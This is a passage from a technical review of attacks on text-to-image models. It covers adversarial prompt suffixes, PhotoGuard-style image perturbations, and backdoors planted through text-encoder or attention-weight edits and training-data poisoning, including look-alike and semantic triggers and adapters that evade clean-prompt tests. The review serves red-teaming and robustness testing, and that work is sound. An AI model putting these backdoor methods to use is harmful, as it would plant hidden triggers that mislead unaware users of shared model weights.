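*CAHS-Attack* searches without gradients, but it doesn't generate images until the end. A genetic algorithm first changes three characters inside the prompt and keeps the best few results. Each becomes the root of a tree, in which every branch adds one more character to the end. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Follow the branches with the lowest average cosine similarity to the clean prompt.
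2. Add a character and score the new prompt.
3. Fill the remaining places with random characters several times, and remember the best complete suffix.
4. Update the averages of all the branches on the path.

Ordinary tree search relies on averages throughout, so it can discard a rare good result in a poor branch. Remembering the best suffix in step 3 prevents this. The paper calls the attack black-box, but it is grey-box because it needs the text encoder.

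The tree accounts for less than a tenth of the total fall in average CLIP score on both short and long prompts. When the researchers replaced it with the fixed suffix "###", the average score was 0.160 on short prompts, compared with 0.149 for the full attack. On long prompts, the scores were 0.257 and 0.253.

*T2VAttack* compares the two kinds of score more directly, and finds that scoring generated videos works far better than scoring embeddings. *PROMPTMINER* shows that an image-scoring loop is practical on newer models, but does not show how often it could override a clean prompt.

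### The cost of one success

An attack's cost is easier to compare if it includes the failed attempts:

$$\text{images per success}=\frac{\text{images per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

| Method | Access | Images per attempt | Success rate | Images per success | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATM, short prompts | White-box | 200 | 91.1% | 220 | Classifier misses the original object |
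| ATM, long prompts | White-box | 200 | 81.2% | 246 | Classifier misses the original object |
| Maus and colleagues | Black-box | About 10,000 | Not comparable | At least 10,000 | Target object appears |
| Zhang, Wang and Liu, five added tokens | Grey-box | 10 | 35.1% | 28 | Target in at least one of ten images |
| MMP-Attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Grey-box | 1 | 86.4% | 1.2 | Target present and original absent |

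The grey-box figures count only the images used to check the result. They exclude reference images, which an attacker can reuse for many prompts, and text search time, which was about six minutes per suffix for MMP-Attack. MMP-Attack's low figure also depends on its very short clean prompts.

ATM needs far fewer images than the black-box search because it uses gradients, but its goal is also easier, since any wrong object will do. The table has no row for SAGE. The number of images SAGE needs depends on the length of the sentence, and checking each finished prompt takes another 100. For RIATIG, the number depends on how many candidates and rounds are used.

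Random changes may take less computation than any of these searches if the goal is only to make the image deviate from the prompt. If the random baseline in ATM's test also used 100 images per prompt, it generated about 126 images per success on short prompts and 242 on long ones, and it needed no gradients. ATM would then have no clear advantage in computation, although it would still succeed on more prompts.

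### When to use generated images

Embedding matching is a sensible first step for most tests of a model with an open text encoder, because it takes much less compute. Image-guided search is worth the extra compute in a few situations.

The clearest case for image-guided search is a closed service. The tester may not know which encoder the service uses, and the service may rewrite prompts before generating an image. The images are then the only reliable feedback. Making 10,000 queries may be too expensive or exceed the service's limits, so the tester could start with suffixes found on an open model and use image scores to improve them.

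Image scores are also useful when the goal includes several conditions. A judge can check for a bird, a beach and no car in the same picture, whereas a single embedding blends these conditions. This requires generating several images per candidate with different seeds.

A tester should try image-guided search before reporting that a model resisted an attack. If an embedding search fails, the model may be robust, or the score may have led the search to the wrong prompts. A search that scores the generated images can help tell which. The report should give the number of images and restarts for each prompt, because a failed search of 200 images is much weaker evidence of robustness than a failed search of 10,000.

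## Attacks through an input image or altered weights

An attacker doesn't have to reword a prompt to change the picture. Altering an input image or the model's weights can do it too.

### Pulling a photo toward a chosen latent

The best-known use of altered pixels is defensive. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj et al., 2023) introduced PhotoGuard, which adds faint noise to a photo before its owner posts it. Edits made with a diffusion model should then look unrealistic. Technically, the photo's owner is the attacker, because the noise makes someone else's model fail.

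An editing model first turns the photo $x$ into a latent with an image encoder $\mathcal{E}$. PhotoGuard's simpler version, the encoder attack, searches for a small change $\delta$ that moves this latent to a chosen one:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z_{\text{target}}\right\|_2^2$$

Salman and colleagues used the latent of a plain grey image as $z_{\text{target}}$. Their limit $\epsilon$ was 16/255, so no colour value could change by more than about 6% of its range. The search took 200 small gradient steps and pulled back any value that exceeded the limit. The encoder's output is easy to shift this far because the attacker can adjust all 786,432 colour values in a 512-by-512 photo, which is 48 for each of the 16,384 numbers in its Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent.

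A perturbation can also push the latent away from the original without aiming anywhere. *DCT-Shield* (2025) contrasts PhotoGuard with a method called EditShield, which solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

An untargeted attack can alter a photo so that its latent moves far from the original in any direction, much as the untargeted prompt search by Zhuang and colleagues accepts any distant embedding. It can also raise the denoiser's prediction error on the altered photo. Both approaches can spoil an edit, but the attacker can't choose what appears instead. In principle, a targeted attack allows that choice. If $z_{\text{target}}$ were the latent of a bird photo, the model would treat an altered photo of a car much like that bird photo. Salman and colleagues aimed at blank or random images, so their results don't show how reliably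 this would work.

The prompt also still affects the result. In one example, a protected photo of two men is edited with a prompt about a wedding. The encoder attack made the edited picture flawed, but the men still wore wedding suits. A second version, the diffusion attack, replaces the encoder in the formula with the whole editing process and aims for a chosen final image, so that the model ignores the prompt as well. Computing gradients through every denoising step needed more than the graphics card's 40 GB of memory, so the attack used only a few steps.

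They tested both versions on 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, comparing each edit of a protected photo with the same edit of the original:

| Change to the photo | PSNR (pixel similarity) | SSIM (structural similarity) | FID (distance between image sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 19.21 | 0.75 | 82.6 |
| Encoder attack | 14.91 | 0.58 | 130.6 |
| Diffusion attack | 13.58 | 0.50 | 167.6 |

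Lower similarity and higher distance mean stronger protection. The search had a specific target, but these measures are untargeted and show only that the edits differed. FID is also unreliable with 60 images. Random noise had an FID of 82.6, even though Salman and colleagues describe the resulting edits as almost identical to the originals.

For each photo, the researchers looked for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the original, then reused it for the protected copy. This selection favours the original, so almost any change to the photo might seem to make the edit worse. The random-noise row is the right baseline because it has the same bias.

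### How long the protection lasts

Salman and colleagues warned that ordinary changes to a protected photo might cancel the noise, and that the noise might not work on later models. Results from later tests partly conflict on how well it works even without these problems. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) covers several protection methods on photographs and artworks, and in most cases the edits still followed the prompt precisely.

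In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six protections, including PhotoGuard, on 2,100 edits. All six were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but still disrupted edits on version 2.0. PhotoGuard's PSNR was 14.7 on version 1.5 and 14.2 on version 2.0.

The studies disagree partly because they tested success differently. Zhao and colleagues mainly compared each edit of a protected photo with the same edit of the unprotected photo, but the two can differ and both be what the editor wanted. However, PhotoGuard also lowered a score that predicts how much people would like an image for its prompt, from 0.107 to −0.248 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so some edits probably did get worse. The tasks also differed, since Zhao and colleagues redrew a masked part of each photo, while the 2025 study varied whole pictures or changed their style.

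Zhao and colleagues also found that the protection largely disappeared after a different generative model reprocessed the photo. They used the same noise limit as Salman and colleagues and judged the visible distortion to be about the most anyone would accept in practice, which leaves little room to strengthen the noise.

Video models weaken the protection in a different way. In *Immune2V*, Long, Kara and colleagues (2026) studied Wan, an open model that animates a still image. The noise disturbed the first part of the video's latent, but the later parts quickly returned to normal. A prompt that matched the photo also pulled the video back toward the undisturbed result during denoising. Their method targets both weaknesses and slowed this return by about a third, but did not stop it.

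Salman and colleagues proposed that developers train each new model to react to the existing noise, so that photos already protected would stay protected against later models. The developers would in effect be planting a backdoor in their own models.

### A trigger in the text encoder

A malicious backdoor uses the same idea without the user's knowledge. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) planted one in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, using a method that *Tuning Just Enough* describes and extends. Their trigger is a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". A person reading "a dog on the bench" can't see that a letter has been swapped, but the swap changes the tokens the encoder receives.

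The attacker makes two copies of the encoder, keeps one unchanged ($F_{\text{old}}$) and trains the other ($F_{\text{new}}$) to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=-\cos\left(F_{\text{new}}(v),F_{\text{old}}(v)\right)-\beta\cos\left(F_{\text{new}}(v'),F_{\text{old}}(y)\right)$$

averaged over many prompts. Here $v$ is a clean prompt, $v'$ is the same prompt with the trigger, and $y$ is the target prompt, such as "a bird on the bench". The first term keeps the encoder's normal behaviour. The second gives the triggered prompt the embedding of the target prompt. The weight $\beta$ is 0.9 in *Tuning Just Enough*.

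The backdoor changes the encoder instead of the prompt, so using the attack requires no suffix search. The denoiser needs no changes because it receives the embedding of a bird. In a rerun on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training all 123 million encoder parameters gave success rates of 98% for replacing the whole prompt, 99% for replacing an object and 98% for changing the style.

### Which of several encoders must change

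Besides T5-XXL, Stable Diffusion 3 uses two CLIP encoders, CLIP-L and the larger CLIP-G. *Tuning Just Enough* tests altering every combination of the three encoders to find the smallest set that works about as well as all three. It then repeats the attack with low-rank adapters, which keep the original weights fixed and train small matrices that are added to them.

| Target | Encoders that must change | Success, all three fully retrained | Success, adapters only | Parameters trained with adapters |
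|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million (0.20%) |
| One object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million (0.11%) |
| Style | Both CLIP encoders | 100% | 100% | 8.1 million (0.14%) |
| Action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million (0.14%) |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the 5.6 billion parameters in all three encoders. At 16 bits per parameter, the adapters would take about 13 to 23 megabytes. Quality on clean prompts hardly changed (the FID was 24.5 for the unaltered model and between 24.3 and 25.0 with adapters), so a tester who runs only clean prompts would probably miss the backdoor.

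Replacing the whole prompt was harder because an unaltered T5 still passes on the original description. Altering only the CLIP encoders gave 70% success, and altering T5 as well raised this to 98%. Replacing an object may be easier than these numbers suggest because the Cyrillic letter is inside the word "dog", so the unaltered encoders may not recognise the word well either. A test with the trigger elsewhere in the prompt would show how much the letter's position helps the attack.

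Which encoder matters also depends on the model. *Tuning Just Enough* mentions an earlier attack on FLUX that turned a dog into a cat by altering T5 alone. This fits FLUX's design, in which T5 supplies the per-token vectors.

The success tests were fairly loose. A classifier checked whether target objects and styles were present, and a vision-language model answered a yes-or-no question for whole prompts and actions. None of these tests required the dog to be gone or the rest of the scene to remain. The unaltered model's listed success rate is 0 for all four kinds of target, which is surprisingly low for styles and actions. A tester should measure these base rates again with the trigger in place.

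An attack that works on an older model may work less well on a newer one. In the same study's tests, EvilEdit, an earlier backdoor that edits the denoiser's weights, replaced objects in 100% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but in only 46% on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger version with two CLIP encoders.

### A trigger made of meaning

Defenders can look for a fixed trigger. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead use a meaning as the trigger, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard" should activate the backdoor as reliably as "Outside in the yard, a cat pursued a butterfly".

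Here, "semantic" describes the trigger. The goal is to produce a fixed scene, such as an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, so this is a specific-target attack. A backdoor triggered by a fixed string can have a semantic goal, as in the style attack on Stable Diffusion 3.

The attack alters the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values for the denoiser's cross-attention. Let $W_0$ be one of these matrices before the attack and $W$ the altered version. Leaving out the weights that balance keys against values, the training minimises

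$$\sum_i\left\|Wc_i-W_0c^*\right\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j\left\|Wr_j-W_0r_j\right\|_2^2$$

where the $c_i$ are the encoded versions of 11 wordings of the trigger, $c^*$ is the encoded target prompt, and the $r_j$ are fragments of the trigger sentences. The first sum makes every wording look like the target to the denoiser. The second keeps incomplete fragments working normally. New wordings can also set off the backdoor because their vectors lie near those of the 11 in training, and multiplying nearby vectors by the same matrix gives nearby results.

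Chen and colleagues report 100% success on 100 new wordings written by GPT-5, an OpenAI language model. Even if the trials were independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of about 97%. In describing their metrics, they don't say who or what judged the images. Across five pairs of triggers and targets, average success was 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL.

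A trigger of this kind can fire when nobody intends it to. To measure this, Chen and colleagues wrote prompts that match only part of the trigger, with 100 prompts of each type, and counted how often the target appeared:

| Type of prompt | Example | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cat | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No chase | "In the yard, this cat is with the butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
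| No butterfly | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No yard | "That kitty quickly pursued the butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | "A kitty is in the garden" | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Three parts missing | "A cat is sleeping on a sofa" | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similar scene | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | A jet flying among clouds | 0.0% | 0.0% |

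On SDXL, more than a third of the prompts about a butterfly without a cat produced the attacker's scene. CLIP similarity to the full trigger doesn't fully explain this, because prompts with no chase were slightly more similar to it than prompts with no cat but set off the backdoor much less often.

Chen and colleagues also report much lower overall rates of 3.0% and 5.7%, compared with 77.8% and 80.9% when they trained without the second sum. The lower rates appear to come from fragments of the trigger sentences, the kind of text the model was trained to ignore. When a full sentence was missing one part, the average rate was 10.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20.3% on SDXL. These are better estimates of what ordinary users would see when they describe something similar.

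### How these attacks compare with changing the prompt

| | Altered prompt | Altered input image | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A new target for each search, but weak against detailed prompts | Affects what the model takes from the image, while the prompt still counts | A target fixed in advance, with high reported success |
| Persistence | Ends when someone rewrites the prompt | May end when someone processes the image or uses another model | Lasts as long as people use that copy of the weights |
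| Access needed | The text encoder, or only the outputs | Usually the image encoder | Write access to weights that other people will run |
| Who gets the wrong picture | Usually the attacker | The person editing the image | A user who doesn't know about the change |

Backdoors look far more reliable than adversarial suffixes. The five-token suffixes of Zhang, Wang and Liu produced the target object in 17.9% of images, compared with 99% for an object backdoor in Stable Diffusion 3. The prompts and judges differed, and the backdoor attacker had an easier task because they could train the model to produce the target. Backdoors are less flexible, however, because a suffix attacker can aim for a different object each time, whereas a backdoor produces only what the attacker built in.

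Further training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their altered Stable Diffusion 1.5 on clean data, the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time. The backdoor also survived the removal of up to 30% of the model's weights. Removing half of the weights disabled it but worsened image quality, raising FID from 23.8 to 47.5.

The people harmed may also differ. Someone who types an adversarial suffix normally knows why the picture is wrong. With a look-alike letter, the attacker has to get the trigger into another person's prompt, and *Tuning Just Enough* suggests that copied prompts or prompt-rewriting tools could carry it. A semantic trigger doesn't need this step, because a user who asks for a cat chasing a butterfly sets it off with their own words, and may take the astronaut for an ordinary model mistake. Testers should examine the exact weights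 that users will run, because a clean result for the developer's original doesn't rule out a backdoor in a modified copy.

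## Why some targets and models are easier to reach

A backdoor attacker can keep training a model until it draws the chosen target, but an attacker who can only add words to a prompt gets much less consistent results across targets. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Shahgir and colleagues turned a horse swimming in a lake into a swan in nine of ten attempts, but failed in all ten attempts to turn the swan into a horse, using the same scene, search method and computing budget. A tester who tried only the first direction could have judged the model very weak, and one who tried only the second could have judged it very robust.

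### Swaps that work in only one direction

The study used pairs of captions that differ in one noun. For each pair, the search looked for a five-token suffix that moves the prompt toward the target caption and away from the clean prompt, using the score given earlier with equal weight on both goals. The search swapped all five tokens in the early steps and gradually lowered the share to 25%, so it could explore widely before refining a suffix.

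Without the pull, the attack only pushes away from the clean prompt, so it is untargeted. Shahgir and colleagues used this setting, with a vocabulary of single keyboard characters, to imitate the attack by Zhuang and colleagues. The imitation could remove things, such as the young man from "a snake and a young man". But suffixes made of such characters couldn't change the flower under a bee into a leaf. The researchers suspect that stray characters can disturb an embedding but can't add information about a new object.

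They wrote 100 pairs by hand and derived 1,000 more from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photos. For the derived pairs, software found the first noun in each caption, a language model suggested a replacement, and filters removed synonyms and words for invisible things. This left 500 pairs, which became 1,000 when each was used in both directions. A few poor pairs remained, such as "Herd of zebras" and "Images of zebras".

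For each hand-written pair they ran ten searches and generated five images from each suffix, or 5,000 images in all. The share of suffixes that succeeded was 26.4% on the hand-written pairs and 18.9% on the derived ones. These averages cover very different cases:

| Scene | Swap | Success | Success in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming in a lake | Horse to swan | 90% | 0% |
| Swimming in an aquarium | Fish to turtle | 90% | 0% |
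| In the sky at sunset | Plane to hot air balloon | 80% | 0% |
| Dancing in the rain | Human to robot | 60% | 0% |
| On a mountain | Cabin to backpack | 90% | 20% |
| Reading in a library | Man to woman | 70% | 50% |
| With a treasure chest | Dragon to knight | 0% | 0% |

Shahgir and colleagues picked most of these examples to show the effect, and ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. An attack with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten times about 6% of the time. But chance can't explain nine successes in one direction and none in the other, and the same pattern appeared in several unrelated scenes. A test report should therefore list both directions of a swap separately.

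### Predicting which swaps will work

Shahgir and colleagues tested three possible predictors of attack success, none of which requires running an attack. One is the base success rate, the share of images generated from the plain target caption that match it, measured on 64 images per caption. If a model often fails to draw something from a plain caption, a suffix probably won't make it appear reliably either. Suppose the target caption produces a matching image 40% of the time, and a prompt passes if at least three of five images match. The caption itself would then pass only about 32% of the time, and a suffix that perfectly imitated it would do no better.

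The second predictor, $\Delta_1$, compares how natural the two captions are. It is the difference between their perplexities. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case OpenAI's text-davinci-003:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $P$ is the probability that the language model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. A swan in a lake is a more ordinary scene than a horse in a lake, so one might expect the swan to be easier to reach.

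The last predictor, $\Delta_2$, uses a caption with a blank in it. Shahgir and colleagues replaced the noun with a padding token, as in "a ___ swimming in a lake", to see what the model draws when the prompt doesn't name an animal. Let $x_T$ be the target caption, $x_S$ the clean prompt and $x_B$ the caption with the blank. If $H$ joins the vectors of all 77 token positions into one and $d(x,y)=1-\cos(H(x),H(y))$ is the distance between two texts, then

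$$\Delta_2=d(x_T,x_B)-d(x_S,x_B)$$

A negative value means that the target caption is closer to the blank than the clean prompt is. The formula printed in the paper uses plain cosines instead of distances, which would reverse the sign. The measure's name, description and aquarium example all fit distances, but a tester should check the sign on a few known pairs before relying on the measure.

The perplexity difference had almost no correlation with attack success (0.05). The base success rate had a weak correlation (0.28) and $\Delta_2$ a moderate one (−0.39), and these two predicted attack success better together than separately. The table shows the average attack success rate for each combination of the two, with the number of pairs in brackets. A high base success rate means at least 90%.

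| Base success rate of the target | $\Delta_2$ | Hand-written pairs, SD 2.1 | Hand-written pairs, SD 1.4 | Derived pairs, SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Negative | 60.0% (27) | 55.3% (19) | 34.9% (239) |
| High | Positive | 17.1% (31) | 25.0% (24) | 21.3% (226) |
| Low | Negative | 17.4% (23) | 11.9% (31) | 12.9% (260) |
| Low | Positive | 4.7% (19) | 6.2% (26) | 8.7% (274) |

On the hand-written pairs, attacks succeeded almost 13 times as often in the best group as in the worst. The 4.7% success rate comes from 190 attacks, so it represents about nine successes, which could all belong to one pair. The pattern was similar on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although suffixes found on one version didn't work on the other.

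The predictors were weaker on the derived pairs, where about two in three attacks failed even in the best group. This may be partly because some of the pairs were poor. The base success rate was a stronger predictor there than $\Delta_2$. With the groups combined, the attack success rate was 28.3% for targets with a high base success rate and 10.7% for the others, compared with 23.4% for negative $\Delta_2$ and 14.4% for positive. The base success rate is probably the better choice for a tester who can measure only one. It also helps explain failures, because it shows whether the model could draw the target at all.

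It isn't clear why the blank has such strong defaults. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an asymmetry that appears without any attack. When a prompt asks for a mouse chasing a cat, image models often draw a cat chasing a mouse. They can draw a mouse chasing a boy, so they are able to show a mouse as the chaser. The researchers suspect that the training data contains far more cats chasing mice than mice chasing cats.

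Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. Stable Diffusion strongly favours a turtle over a fish in "a ___ in an aquarium", even though most people would expect a fish and fish are probably more common in the training data. Shahgir and colleagues leave the reason open.

### What the added words contribute

Many of the successful suffixes name the target. The one that turned a guitar into a piano ended with "piano", and the one that turned a human into a robot contained "robot". When Shahgir and colleagues blocked the exact word, the search found synonyms or split the word, as in "cast le" for a castle, and succeeded just as often. Their success rates therefore partly measure which object the model draws when the prompt names two. The control suggested for MMP-Attack, adding only the target's name, is just as necessary here.

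When Zhang, Wang and Liu used a stricter word filter, their search found indirect names for the targets: "deere", from the tractor maker John Deere, for a tractor, "spitfire" for a warplane, and "pollo", Spanish for chicken, for a rooster. Targets with well-known brands, nicknames or foreign names probably give an attacker more ways around such a filter.

Some swaps need more tokens than others. Two tokens, "chained porsche", were enough to turn a red panda in a forest into a car, but the guitar swap needed all five. Colours were especially hard to change. Every attempt to turn a red car blue failed, while swaps between a sapling and a towering tree, or a roaring and a sleeping lion, often worked in at least one direction. Shahgir and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that an added "blue" can colour the sky or a shop front instead of the car.

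Longer clean prompts are also harder to attack. *CAHS-Attack* reports that changing three characters and adding three reduced the similarity between the clean and adversarial prompts' embeddings from 1 to 0.185 for short prompts, but only to 0.328 for long ones. Zhuang's genetic search reduced it to 0.600 for short prompts and 0.797 for long ones. This fits the attacks' weaker effect on images generated from long prompts.

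Zhang, Wang and Liu found that prompts which CLIP assigns to the target category work about three times as often as adversarial prompts in general. Their figures for each suffix length help show why longer suffixes succeed more often:

| Added tokens | All adversarial prompts that worked | Prompts assigned to the target that worked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Two | 14.6% | 57.0% |
| Three | 24.4% | 73.2% |
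| Four | 30.3% | 70.3% |
| Five | 35.1% | 74.3% |

A prompt worked if at least one of ten images showed the target. Even with only one added token, 60% of the prompts that CLIP assigned to the target worked. At most 8% of one-token prompts can have passed this text check, because a higher share would have pushed the overall success rate above 4.8%. The same calculation gives a limit of 47% for five-token prompts. Extra tokens therefore probably help mainly by giving the search more chances to reach the target's part of the embedding space.

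### What early attention maps can predict

A prompt can match the target according to the text encoder and still fail to produce it. The denoiser's early attention maps can sometimes indicate what the image will show. Zhang, Wang and Liu recognised the target's outline in 83.6% of successes, but this figure probably comes from a small sample, because only about 48 of the 1,000 one-token prompts succeeded. A person who already knows the target may also find its outline more easily.

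In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly, with clean prompts on newer models. They trained a small network to predict, from early attention maps, the quality score that an automatic judge would give the finished image. The predictions had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the judge's scores on SDXL, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. For separating good images from bad ones, the area under the ROC curve was above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

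Their examples from FLUX show the attention patterns the network can detect. Attention to an object's word gathered in one compact area when the model was going to draw the object, but when attention was scattered, the object often came out distorted or missing. In a playroom scene, the attention map for "building blocks" was already scattered at step 5, and the finished picture had no blocks.

HEaD+, introduced in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026), uses the same signal to save computation. It combines attention maps with a forecast of the final image to predict whether every requested object will appear, and restarts with another seed if one is likely to be missing.

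Neither study tested adversarial prompts. A tester with access to the model's weights could still try the method, because an image-guided search may generate thousands of images, most of which fail. Stopping the ones predicted to fail after a few steps would make the search take much less computation. The tester would first need to check that the predictions hold for adversarial prompts, since suffixes may produce attention patterns that ordinary prompts don't.

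### What T5 and several encoders change

Most of this evidence comes from models with CLIP as their only text encoder. FLUX.1 takes its token-by-token vectors from T5, and attacks built for Stable Diffusion have transferred poorly to it. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) analysed why in *Erased, But Not Forgotten* and found two main obstacles for prompt attacks.

The main obstacle is that T5 encodes words differently from CLIP. Some CLIP-based methods look for a direction in embedding space that represents a concept by averaging the embedding differences between pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept. Zhuang and colleagues found their key dimensions in much the same way. Jiang and colleagues computed such a direction from 50 pairs and looked up the vocabulary words closest to it. The five nearest words were all closely related to the concept with CLIP, but with T5 they were "matter",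 "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline", all unrelated to it.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's embeddings capture similarity between words, while T5's depend on the whole sentence. They tested only one concept, which is fairly weak evidence for a general claim, but the test does show that one method for finding useful words fails with T5. A search that compares whole prompts, like the one by Shahgir and colleagues, might still work because it doesn't need single words to have a stable direction.

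The other obstacle is computing time. Jiang and colleagues write that a gradient search can take more than 20 minutes per prompt. MMP-Attack takes six, but the longer time wouldn't stop a determined attacker. The search is probably slow mainly because T5's vectors and networks are large. T5's output for a prompt in FLUX can hold 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, almost 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's 77 vectors of 768. Jiang and colleagues partly blame the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, but T5 has fewer tokens than CLIP (32,100 compared with 49,408).

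T5's use of the tokens on both sides of a word could also help an attacker. A suffix can change the vector of "car" in T5, which it can't do in CLIP. Nobody seems to have measured which of these differences matters most.

The few attack results on models that use T5 don't settle the question. SAGE succeeded against DeepFloyd, which uses T5 alone, but its attack was untargeted and white-box. In *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), attacks designed for Stable Diffusion also scored highly on FLUX models. These included versions with no defence to overcome, so the scores are weak evidence that the attacks steered the models.

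Models with several encoders are also harder to attack because one string has to work on all of them. For SDXL, which has two CLIP encoders, Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for the character edits that maximized the average embedding change across both. Editing characters is convenient here because every encoder receives the same text. CLIP and T5 split text into different tokens, so a search over CLIP's tokens has to turn each candidate back into text before T5 can process it.

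The backdoor experiments in *Tuning Just Enough* suggest that a search on Stable Diffusion 3 should focus on the CLIP encoders, unless the attacker wants to replace the whole scene. The researchers suggest that actions were the hardest target because they also depend on spatial relationships that the denoiser itself determines.

EvilEdit and Personalization, two older object backdoors in the study, worked less well on SDXL. Personalization's success rate fell from 92% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 6% on SDXL, while the rate for a backdoor planted in the text encoders went from 99% to 98%. A suffix has much less control over an encoder than retraining does, so these results don't predict a suffix's success rate.

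### What is known about current generators

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published how often an adversarial suffix steers Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX or a 2026 generator toward a harmless target such as a bird. The best available evidence of steering through the prompt is the sign-text experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, but it used readable text, so it doesn't show whether an optimised suffix would work.

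A tester can start with the base success rate, which is easy to measure on a new model. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the researchers asked two newer models for pictures with several objects. Without any attack, the success rate fell steeply as they added objects:

| Objects in the prompt | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
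| Two | 81% | 82% |
| Three | 63% | 72% |
| Four | 44% | 59% |
| Five | 29% | 38% |
| Six | 18% | 24% |

The older models may have done worse. The HEaD+ study found all four requested objects in 27% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 31% from version 2, but it used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

With four objects in the clean prompt, FLUX.1 dev fails in 56% of images, so an untargeted attack that did nothing would appear to succeed more than half the time. The same failures would make an entity swap that must keep the other three objects look less successful than it is, since even the plain target caption would fail about as often.

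A model that draws more things correctly can also be easier to attack. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) covers services that save partly finished images and reuse them for similar prompts. An attacker can plant prompts that make a logo appear in other users' pictures. The logo appeared more often with FLUX than with Stable Diffusion 3, which often failed to draw it even when the prompt asked for it directly. Complicated logos did worst on Stable Diffusion 3 because their fine lines could vanish during denoising. Stable Diffusion 3 was harder to attack only because it often couldn't draw the target, so its lower attack rate isn't evidence of better security.

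Some newer image generators don't use diffusion. Unified autoregressive models, such as LIQUID and Janus-Pro, use a single network to produce both text and images. They represent an image as a sequence of tokens and predict them one at a time, as a language model does with text. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) planted what they describe as the first backdoors in autoregressive image generation.

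In one version, the attacker only needs to slip examples into the training data. Braun and colleagues made 500 images for each of three symbols, including a pear logo, and paired them with prompts that contained an ordinary-looking trigger. They found that altering 1% of the training examples was enough to link the trigger to the symbol. On Janus-Pro, the attack succeeded 63.1% of the time on average.

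Another version of the attack requires access to the model's weights. The attacker trains LIQUID to produce the same image-token probabilities for a prompt containing the trigger as an unaltered copy produces for a prompt naming the target. When the trigger was a common word such as "cool", 55% of LIQUID's outputs carried the planted message in both the picture and the text. The picture and text match because the picture's tokens stay in the model's context and influence the text that follows.

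Both versions change the model, so they don't show how easily someone could steer it through the prompt. LIQUID has no separate text encoder, which rules out the usual grey-box search with a public copy of CLIP. A tester with the weights could instead search for a suffix that makes a target image's tokens more probable, while a tester without them would have to score finished images. Neither approach appears to have published success rates on these models.

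## Measuring success and control

Published success rates for attacks on image generators range from near zero to more than 90%, partly because researchers measure success in different ways. A tester should settle the method before generating any adversarial images:

1. Write the success test as yes-or-no questions about a single image, such as "Is there a real bird?", "Is there a car?" and "Is this a beach?"
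2. Fix the clean prompts, the targets, the seeds and the number of images per prompt.
3. Choose a judge, and check it against people on images from the attack itself.
4. Choose the counting rule, which turns the verdicts on a prompt's images into one verdict on the prompt.
5. Run the clean prompts with the same seeds, judge and rule to get the base rate.
6. Plan to report separately how much of the original picture survived, along with the share of images that met every condition.

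A tester who picks the counting rule after seeing the results can make the same attack look strong or weak.

### What the counting rule does to one result

In the object attack by Zhang, Wang and Liu, the version that replaces words produced the target in 25.7% of single images. Suppose every image had this chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten images shows the target would be $1-0.743^{10}$, or 95%. Shahgir and colleagues required most of the images to match, such as three out of five. The chance of that would be

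$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.257^{\,j}\;0.743^{\,5-j}\approx 0.11$$

The same attack would have a success rate of 95% under one rule and 11% under the other.

Of the 1,000 pairs of clean prompt and target, a reported 44.8% produced the target in at least one of ten images. These 448 pairs produced it in 5.7 of ten images on average (25.7% of all images divided by 44.8% of pairs), while the other 552 never did, so the images for each pair were far from independent.

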